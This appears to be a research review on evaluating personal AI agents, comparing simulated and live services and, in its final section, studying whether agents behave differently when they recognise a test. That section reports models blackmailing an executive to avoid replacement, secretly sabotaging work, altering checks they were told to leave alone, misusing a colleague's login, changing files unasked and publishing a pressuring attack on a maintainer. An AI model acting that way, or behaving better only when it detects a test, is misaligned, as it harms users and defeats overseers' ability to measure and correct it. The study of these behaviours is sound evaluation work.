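- A model scores each part of the work from 1 to 5 against written descriptions of poor, partial and full success, taking the other two sets of findings into account.

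A run passes if its weighted score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3. A page that won't load doesn't automatically fail the run.

The agent receives the request in ordinary language and works on it before learning what format to submit the result in. This makes the request more natural than in WebArena Verified, although a file in the wrong format still scores zero.

The criteria can also cover needs that the user never mentioned. In one task, a user plans to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, to rent out for short stays, and wants a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol noted that the property must be legally eligible but didn't look up the local rules, so it lost points. A verifier that only compared its answer with a list of market figures would have missed that omission.

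*AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) also scores everyday tasks against criteria. Its judge marks each criterion as met or not met and searches the web to check facts that may have changed.

Huang and colleagues used weighted kappa to measure how far people agree with GPT-5.4, the EverydayBench judge. Weighted kappa is a measure of agreement, with partial credit for near misses, that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

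| Judgement | Judge and people | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a page supports a claim (90 claims) | 0.709 | 0.810 |
| How good a part of the work is (72 parts) | 0.628 | 0.642 |

On quality, the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, but that agreement is not especially high. Using a closely related statistic, Caban proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory tests and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to deploy an agent. By that standard, neither the judge nor a second person is reliable enough on quality. Reporting agreement is still useful. Of the 55 papers on evaluating agents that Caban surveyed, 26 gave no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

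Huang and colleagues also planted 472 faults in the agents' sourced claims. Their method caught 90.7% of the faults overall, but only 85.8% of those that changed a single value, such as a price. Missing about one wrong value in seven is a real weakness for someone with a £30 limit. The method also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims.

The pass mark has a large effect on the results. At the pass mark of 85%, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 share first place, each passing 54.55% of tasks. Opus 5.5 would pass 85.71% at a pass mark of 75%, and 11.69% at 95%. The ranking of the 19 combinations of model and harness changes little between pass marks of 75% and 90%. The pass rates are therefore more useful for comparing agents than for estimating how often a user would be satisfied.

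### The same answers a month later

Huang and colleagues saved one set of results for all 77 tasks and scored it again later to see how quickly answers go out of date.

| When scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| At once | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

The agent's work was identical each time. When another saved set was scored five times with no wait between runs, the average moved by less than one point, so changes on the web probably explain most of the fall.

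Whether the lower score is fairer depends on what the tester wants to know. A recommended bag that now costs $80 is no use to someone with $75, so the later score measures whether the recommendation is still useful. But the agent did nothing wrong if the bag cost $70 when it looked. To compare agents, a tester should score all of them promptly, or at least after the same delay.

Fresh runs gave steadier results. Huang and colleagues ran three agents twice, 30 days apart, and scored each run at about the time it took place. Scores did not generally decline, and the agents' ranking by average score stayed the same. The criteria also stayed the same, whereas a tester using a fixed answer key would have had to update it between the two rounds.

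On individual tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between two agents (87.4%) came out the same way both times. But the gaps between these three agents were large compared with the changes from run to run, so the result isn't evidence that closely matched agents would keep their ranking.

EverydayBench can allow so much freedom partly because its agents produce recommendations, plans and files, which a judge can read afterwards along with the sources. If an agent bought a bag and messaged a friend about it, the judge would also need to know what the shop and the friend received, and testers can rarely see that on a live site.

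A resettable shop does reveal it, and its operator could check the stored data against criteria. For the filter errand, a program could look for exactly one new order, for any product listed as a water filter, at under £30. That would accept all four filters without anyone listing them. The program could accept a message to the right Maya in either app, and a model would only have to decide whether the message asks about Thursday. Someone would still have to decide whether a second, politer reminder counts as a mistake.

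## Whether scores in simulation predict scores on live services

A tester can check every database row of a simulated order without learning whether the agent could have placed that order in a real shop. The useful evidence comes from paired comparisons, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks in simulation and on live services. Only a few exist, mostly on shops and phones. Comparing ClawBench scores with scores from closed benchmarks doesn't answer the question, because the tasks and the scoring differ too.

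### Three kinds of match

A simulation can predict live results in three different senses.

| What matches | Example | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Averages | An agent that passes 70% of tasks in simulation passes about 70% live | Someone deciding whether an agent is reliable enough to use |
| Rankings | The agent that does best in simulation also does best live | Someone choosing between agents |
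| Individual tasks | The agent fails the same tasks in both places | A developer looking for faults, or a user with one particular errand |

If every agent got the same result on every task in simulation and on live services, the average scores and rankings would match too. But matching averages don't show that the task results match, because an agent could pass 50 tasks out of 100 in both settings without passing any of the same ones. The rankings can also match when every agent's average score in simulation differs from its average on live services.

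In robotics, *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) similarly judges simulators more by whether robots' rankings and patterns of failure match those in the real world than by whether their success rates do. Rankings may also be easier to preserve. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found on eight benchmarks that rankings held up better than absolute scores when testers ran only some of the tasks, but it didn't move any of those tasks to live services.

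A correct ranking of agents can still mislead readers about how much better the best one is. *Same Executions, Different Gaps* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same recorded runs after changing only the judge's rule. The original rule asked whether the agent had probably finished the task, and the new one asked whether the record supported that conclusion. The change could remove most of an agent's reported lead without altering the ranking.

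### Three real shops and their twins

Savadikar and colleagues ran the most direct test for shopping. They built close copies, or twins, of three real shops and had GPT-5 attempt matching tasks in the twins and the originals, with three runs of each. The twins resemble their originals more than ShopGym's usual shops do, because they use the real products and an extra agent checked that the pages looked alike. The result is therefore weaker evidence about shops with invented products.

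GPT-5 succeeded in 72.7% of runs on the real shops and 72.4% on the twins. The runs were about equally long, at 13.1 and 13.3 steps. The last column of the table is not from the study and is explained below.

| Kind of task | Real shops | Twins | Pairs that luck alone would split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an exact product | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0% |
| Find a substitute | 88.9% | 93.3% | 16% |
| Browse a collection | 80.0% | 77.8% | 33% |
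| Use a filter | 66.7% | 75.8% | 41% |
| Long shopping journey | 60.4% | 55.6% | 49% |
| Look up the returns policy | 44.4% | 66.7% | 52% |
| Look up the shipping policy | 11.1% | 22.2% | 28% |
| All tasks | 72.7% | 72.4% | 40% |

The averages are nearly tied partly because differences between tasks cancel out. Filters and policy lookups were easier on the twins, which Savadikar and colleagues attribute to simpler page code and shorter policy pages, while long journeys were slightly harder. The biggest gap, 22 points on returns policies, may reflect a difference of only two successful runs. The policy percentages are all multiples of one ninth, which would fit one task per shop run three times, so GPT-5 probably succeeded in four of nine runs on the real shops and six of nine on the twins.

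Success rates on the seven kinds of task have a correlation of 0.954 between real shops and twins, so the same kinds of task were hard in both. The scores themselves may still differ, because the correlation would be just as high if the twins added 20 points to every score. It also depends heavily on the easiest and hardest kinds of task, exact product searches and shipping policies, and falls to about 0.78 without them.

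### How often would two runs differ anyway?

In 26.8% of the matched pairs, GPT-5 succeeded in one place and failed in the other. That sounds like a lot for a copy, but an agent that repeats a task in the same shop doesn't always get the same result either. If it has a chance p of success on the real shop and q on the twin, and the runs are independent, the chance that they end differently is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

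If every task had been equally hard, with p = 0.727 and q = 0.724, the two results would be expected to differ by chance in 39.8% of pairs, which is more than the study found.

The tasks were not equally hard, though, and this lowers the baseline, because two runs of a task that the agent always passes never differ. The last column of the table therefore applies the formula to each kind of task separately. The seven results average 31%, and the figure for the whole test would be higher if long journeys make up much of the test.

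Difficulty presumably also varies within each kind of task, which lowers the baseline further. If each task had the same chance of success on the twin as on the real shop, the expected share of split pairs would be 2m(1 − m) − 2v, where m is the average chance of success and v is its variance across tasks. A standard deviation of about 25 percentage points would give 26.8%. That much variation is quite believable for a mix of easy searches and long journeys, so a perfect twin could have produced this result.

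But an imperfect twin could also produce these split pairs. Claude Opus 5 had a fairly similar average in Thinkingbox, but on most tasks it either passed every attempt or failed every attempt, so two attempts at the same task would differ at most about 15% of the time. If GPT-5 was that consistent on the real shops, more than two-fifths of the split pairs would need another explanation, such as differences between the shops and their twins.

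To interpret the 26.8%, a tester needs to know how often two runs on the same real shop end differently. Savadikar and colleagues don't report this, although they could calculate it from their three runs of each task. Until someone does, the figure is not good evidence for or against the twins. Similarly, *Emergence WebVoyager* notes that it is unclear whether agents' published scores on WebVoyager, which also uses live sites, are stable from one run to the next.

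The matching averages are better evidence, but still limited. The published percentages are consistent with roughly 330 runs in each setting. That many runs make a large gap on these three shops unlikely, but a gap of five points is still plausible. Three shops is also a very small sample. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar success on real shops and twins, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so even a perfect match in their order would be weak evidence.

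GPT-5 also judged all the runs, including its own. About 40% of the failures in both places involved missing a page address that the task required. That requirement comes from the test rather than the shop, so it probably makes the two sets of scores look more alike. Most of the researchers work at Shopify, which sells software for running online shops and would benefit from a convincing substitute for live ones. But they publish the less flattering figures, including the 26.8%, and say that the twins are not replicas.

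### Earlier tests on Amazon and eBay

Checking a simulated shop against a real one predates most of the benchmarks discussed here. *WebShop* (2022) trained two small models in its simulated shop, then tested them on Amazon and eBay without further training, alongside a simple rule that searched for the whole instruction and bought the first result. Its builders scored 100 shopping instructions on each site by hand. *LASER* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) did the same on Amazon with an agent based on GPT-4.

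| Success rate | WebShop | Amazon | eBay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 10% | 19% | 7% |
| Model trained on human examples | 29% | 27% | 21% |
| Same, with reinforcement learning | 29% | 25% | 21% |
| LASER | 50% | 62% | not tested |
| People | 60% | 65% | 40% |

The rankings in simulation largely carried over to Amazon and eBay. The two trained models scored almost the same in simulation and stayed close on both sites, with the rule below them and people above. The average scores carried over less reliably. The trained models scored within four points of their simulated results on Amazon, but the rule's success rate nearly doubled there, and people scored 20 points lower on eBay than in simulation.

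LASER scored 12 points higher on Amazon than in the simulation. Ma and colleagues think this is because Amazon has a better search engine. With 100 instructions, though, some of the gain could be luck. A simulation can leave out things that help an agent as well as things that hinder it. However, these agents only had to choose a product, and LASER had to stop when it decided to buy.

### Phones and software tools

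In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) simulated 28 phone apps and trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to use them. They then ran 59 tasks on a real Android phone with both the original model and the trained one.

| | Simulator | Real phone |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.9% | 32.2% |
| After training | 76.7% | 72.9% |

These averages are close, even though the real apps had different contacts and content. But Wu and colleagues chose the 59 tasks from those on which at least one version had some success in the simulator. Both versions nearly always failed another 189 tasks in the simulator, and the researchers tried only 15 of these on the phone. Both versions failed all 15, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 18%. The study is also weak evidence about rankings, because the two versions are so far apart that almost any test would rank them correctly.

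Small differences in the setup can affect scores more than the apps themselves. On 12 of the tasks that asked for information, the untrained model succeeded 2.1% of the time in the simulator and 25.0% on the phone. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to an answer form that the model had to fill in only in the simulator. The form may be the cause, but they chose these tasks partly because the untrained model rarely passed them in the simulator, so its success rate was likely to be higher on a new attempt anyway.

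For software tools, how well simulated scores predict live ones depends on the simulator. *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the same requests with real online tools and with two simulators. Both models did about as well with MirrorAPI, a model trained to imitate the tools, as with the real ones. They did much worse when an ordinary GPT-4o made up the tools' responses. A tester who asks a general-purpose model to simulate the tools may therefore get scores that are too low.

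The *AgentSociety Challenge* (2025) provides the only comparison with enough agents to reveal much about rankings, but it was a contest in modelling website users and making recommendations to them, which is a different kind of task. Agents' scores on simulated data correlated with their scores on real data at 0.97 for the 179 agents in one half of the contest and 0.92 for the 196 in the other.

Its organisers also included the kind of baseline that ShopGym lacks, by comparing agents' scores on two separate samples of real data. These correlated at only 0.73 and 0.58. Replacing one of the samples with a mixture of real and simulated data gave correlations of 0.75 and 0.76, so the mixture predicted performance on fresh real data at least as well as more real data did. The same check would be useful for agents that buy things, since predicting what a user likes doesn't involve completing a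 checkout.

### Agents trained in invented worlds

If an agent learns in a simulation and then does well on a live service, the simulation must have got something right. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained a model to predict how websites, apps and tools respond to an agent, then used it to simulate a search engine for 1,000 invented worlds. One world had a 2029 smartphone market with real brands but fictional phones. The team trained a second model to search in these worlds, then tested it on WideSearch, a benchmark for collecting information from the real web.

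Its score for correct items rose from 34.0% to 50.3%. The same starting model reached 45.6% when it trained with a live search engine instead.

This is evidence that practice in simulation can be useful, but only indirect evidence about whether scores in simulation predict scores on live services. The simulated search engine was deliberately unrealistic. Its instructions were to "tease information without fully answering", so that the agent would have to open the pages. Agents trained this way went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while those trained on live search dropped to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information. An agent could easily score lower on a search engine that hides answers than on a real one.

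In the team's own test of how accurately the larger simulator predicts real responses, it scored lowest on search, at 37.8, compared with 68.5 for software engineering. Evidently, a simulator can predict search responses poorly and still train agents to search better. The deliberate difficulties also seem to matter. On Tool Decathlon, which tests the use of many kinds of software, training in an ordinary simulation lowered the score from 32.4% to 31.5%, while training with planned errors and missing results raised it to 36.1%.

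Other training results are mixed. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found that agents trained on saved or simulated web data did consistently worse than agents trained on the live web, although different teams built them differently. In *PhoneWorld* (2026), replacing half of a model's training on real phone apps with training on copies raised its average score on real phones from 40.7% to 45.3%.

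These gains don't show what score a simulator would give a particular agent, or whether it would rank two agents correctly. Finding out would require testing the finished agents both in the simulator and on live services.

### Email and chat

Nobody appears to have published a paired test of this kind for email or chat. Several teams have built imitation services and compared their responses with those of real services, but they did not compare agents' success on the two.

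*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) recorded how Gmail, Slack and three other services respond to commands from real accounts, then compared its imitations of those services with the recordings. It found and fixed 11 recurring kinds of bug this way. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) sent valid and deliberately faulty commands to real services such as Slack, and had a model write imitations that respond in the same way.

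*ClawEnvKit* (2026) argues that mock services are good enough, because an agent that sends a correct command to a mock Gmail has shown the skill it would need for the real one. That is convincing for the command itself, but it doesn't cover finding the right person named Maya among years of old messages, or dealing with her reply, which a language model may not imitate well.

MobileGym comes closest to a paired test, since its apps include WeChat and text messages. But its published results don't separate those apps from the rest. Wu and colleagues also left out of the phone test some tasks that needed an existing conversation, which they couldn't recreate on a real phone. Such tasks would be the most useful for evaluating a personal assistant.

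Agents may also look safer in simulation than they are. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports consistently higher rates of unsafe behaviour on more realistic safety benchmarks than on less realistic ones that test similar risks. The benchmarks may differ in other ways too, so realism may not be the cause.

Some failures happen outside the software. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real smart homes. All 240 trials with lights passed in an advanced simulator, but a camera in the real homes recorded 42 failures that lasted less than a second, which a check of the final state would have missed. An email can fail in a similar way if the server accepts it but Maya's spam filter hides it.

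A paired test for email would be fairly easy to set up. Wang, Niu and colleagues already used dedicated test accounts on real services, and a tester who owns both the sending and receiving accounts can let an agent send real messages without bothering anyone. The agent could do each task twice on the real service and once on the imitation. If results differed between the real service and the imitation no more often than between the two real runs, the imitation would be a good stand-in for those tasks.

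## Whether agents act differently when they recognise a test

Paired tests of simulated and live services measure whether an agent finishes its errand, but not how it behaves along the way, such as whether it would use Maya's saved card after the user's own card failed. Choosing the right filter takes the same skill in a simulated shop as in a real one, even if the agent can tell which it is in. But the agent might decide differently about Maya's card if it thinks that no money will move or that someone is checking. A simulation could therefore measure skill accurately but conduct inaccurately.

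*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) points out that when an agent recognises a test, the result can be wrong in either direction. The test overstates the risk if the agent does harmful things it would avoid in reality because it recognises a simulation, and understates the risk if the agent behaves better than usual because it recognises that its conduct is being tested.

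### A simulated company mailbox

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that put models from several developers to work for an invented company. Each model had a business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from emails that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The set-up discouraged the model from discussing the threat with colleagues, and some models blackmailed the executive.

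The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 whether it thought the scenario was real. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the scenario was a test, according to a team member quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference. The model reached its own conclusion in each run rather than being assigned one, so something else may have made it more likely both to blackmail and to call the situation real.

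If the belief was the cause, though, recognition could distort a score badly. Suppose a model blackmails at these two rates. If it recognises the test in half its runs, the tester measures a blackmail rate of 31%. If a later version recognises the test in nine runs out of ten, the measured rate falls to 11%, and the tester might report a large improvement even though the model would behave just as badly in a real company.

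### Was the scenario too contrived?

Critics can object that the researchers left models almost no option but blackmail, and the team member's account supports this. Getting models to blackmail "wasn't trivial", and the researchers kept adding details: the chief executive was unreachable, employees had already failed to change the decision, and the replacement was imminent. These details served to "funnel models toward seeing harmful actions as their only option".

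The researchers don't claim that such cases are common. The same team member attributed the lack of real cases to limits on agents at the time, which could often read emails but not send them, or needed a person's approval to act. In a follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) call their simulated cases "early warning signs" that developers should study before they give agents more authority. They also warn that their failure rates are a poor guide to which model is safest, because they were searching for failures and tailored some details to particular models.

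That is a good defence of the claim that models can behave this way, but it doesn't show how often they would. The argument from limited permissions is also weaker now that personal agents can send messages and spend money. Lynch and colleagues mention a real case in which a volunteer who maintains a software library rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind.

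They also note that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail test. A lower score alone can't rule out that part of the improvement comes from newer models recognising a famous scenario.

Agents don't always behave better when they suspect a test, either. In one of the follow-up's scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered with its assigned work in 7 of those 12 runs, and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

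### How well models tell tests from real use

Researchers usually measure recognition by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it comes from a test or from real use. They summarise the answers with AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing at random gives an AUROC of 0.5, and always scoring the test transcript higher gives 1.

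In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, giving nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, some from newer tests. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a user or a grader would receive the result. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. The most recent models in the study came out in March 2026, so today's are probably better still.

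The choice of real transcripts affects these scores. Every model rated real conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 as more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models. A tester whose real transcripts are mostly Claude conversations would therefore get a different AUROC from one whose transcripts are mostly GPT conversations.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working, so counting unprompted mentions gives a lower estimate of test recognition than asking directly. In simulated research work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier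 could separate test prompts from real ones using only the internal activity of six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 for each.

### What gives a test away

Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute distinguish cues in the environment from cues in the task. In their experience, simulated environments often contain suspiciously convenient tools, obviously fake tool responses and users who don't behave like real ones.

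*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines the reasons a model gave when it correctly identified coding sessions as simulated. The model often called the sessions "too clean", or cited odd user behaviour, artificial pressure or contradictory tool results.

Small details can also affect whether an agent thinks it is being tested. In one *EvalDetectBench* task, the agent learns that someone will grade its final message. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as decisive evidence of a test, while GPT-5.4 reasoned that people review real work too.

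Several tests of personal assistants contain similar cues. MyPCBench's user is a sitcom character, and in ShellBench a restaurant emails to explain its own confusing listing. ClawBench uses real websites, but the agent still works for a fictional person with an empty browser. *EvalDetectBench* includes no imitation shops or phones, so it doesn't show whether agents notice such cues. A tester could find out by asking its questions about recorded runs from REAL or Gaia2.

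Making a simulation more realistic does little to hide a test when the task itself is suspicious. Souly and colleagues recreated ordinary coding tasks in an improved simulation, and even the best model could tell them from real sessions only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models still recognised scenarios about sabotaging research as tests in the same simulation. An order for a water filter can seem real, but a mailbox that contains both a threat and blackmail material will probably look like a test, however natural its emails are.

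### Making simulations harder to recognise

Much of this work uses Petri, an open-source tool in which one model tests another by playing the user and inventing the tools' responses. To measure realism, a judge model compares a simulated transcript with a real one and picks the more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the simulation, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. The measure is sensitive to details such as which transcript comes first.

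Kissane and colleagues used five coding scenarios to test whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cheat by altering checks that its user had told it to leave alone. Giving the testing model real instructions, tool descriptions and code to copy from raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge failed to pick out the simulation. Claude cheated about as often in the more realistic version. That is mildly reassuring, but the judge still picked out the simulation in about two-thirds of pairs, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain that it is being tested.

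With the same materials, the win rate stayed near zero for a scenario in which the agent could resist being shut down. The researchers raised the rate to 15.0% by rewriting the scenario, then to 19.3% by adding the real materials.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, instead used more computation. At each step, the testing model drafted four possible moves and revised each twice, using criticism from a copy of the model under test. That copy then chose the move that looked most like real use.

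| Model under test | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The tests became more realistic partly through a loss of control, as they drifted away from what the tester wanted to examine. A score for how closely they matched the tester's aim, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and by less for the other three models.

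Scores for concerning behaviour also rose for three of the models and fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues explain this by changes in the test scenarios, without assuming that the three models had been on their best behaviour in the original tests or that GPT-5.5 had been playing along with a simulation. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 often took drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and could reach nobody in charge. The more realistic tests made a responsible person available, and GPT-5.5 went to that person instead. The new tests also replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler ones, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 in particular was more likely to go along with.

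Making a test more realistic can change the situation as well as the agent's belief about whether it is being tested. To isolate the effect of recognition, a tester would have to give the agent the same choice each time and change only the cues that suggest a test.

### Starting from real records

Testers can avoid inventing most of a scenario by starting from a record of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply.

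To check whether this reduced recognition, they compared real conversations with conventional tests, using GPT-5.2 throughout.

| Sign of recognition | Conventional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the transcript a test when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasons that someone is testing its conduct | 1.2–26.8% (conduct tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasons about how others oversee or check its work | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

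The rebuilt conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures. For the first measure, this means the model labelled at most about 14% of the rebuilt conversations as tests.

The method also predicted fairly well how models behaved after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. Its estimates of the rates themselves were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same. The largest error was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the rebuilt environment and the real one.

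Those differences matter more for an agent that acts, because the record has no responses to actions the old model didn't take. In a trial with coding agents, the team had another model supply the missing responses. When that model had the original record, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only access to real services, a judge mistook the simulated work for the real work 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without those aids. Simulating a personal assistant's work would require similar copies of the user's mailbox and accounts, which are harder to share than code.

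A tester who uses real records also gives up control over which situations come up. Real records contain few rare situations, and a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. Outsiders usually can't obtain recent records. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

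Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, try to recover some of that control by cutting 100 public recordings of real coding sessions partway through and having a model play the user and steer the rest towards a chosen temptation. The realism win rate was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the original sessions, while tests built from scratch scored 0.29. The comparison with the originals used only ten sessions, but the researchers also checked all 900 runs for suspicion and found five in which the agent seemed unsure whether the situation was real.

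Ordinary situations were enough to reveal unwanted behaviour. When users only asked questions about their code, Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra. A shopping agent that behaved the same way might order a cheaper filter when the user had only asked whether there was one.

But the steering was gentle, and sometimes the temptation never appeared. In a scenario about using a colleague's login without permission, some agents never came across the login. Agents misused it in 1% to 6% of runs, depending on the model, but these rates include runs in which the agent had no chance to do so. If an agent found the login in only half of its runs, a rate of 6% would mean that it misused the login in 12% of the runs where it could. Testers should therefore report how often the temptation appeared.

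### Suspicion in real use

Agents can also suspect a test when there isn't one. Many of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 labelled as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated real conversations with harmful requests as less realistic than ordinary coding sessions.

Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still represent real use when an agent suspects it is being tested, as long as the same task would arouse the same suspicion in real use. The argument works for common tasks, where testers can compare suspicion in tests with suspicion in real use. It is harder to apply to rare, high-stakes tasks, because there are few real cases to compare with.

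An agent's false belief that it is in a test can itself be dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models gained access to real outside systems during security exercises, and found that models told they were in a simulation tended to discount signs that their surroundings were real. A shopping agent that made the same mistake could spend its user's money in the belief that the purchases were simulated.
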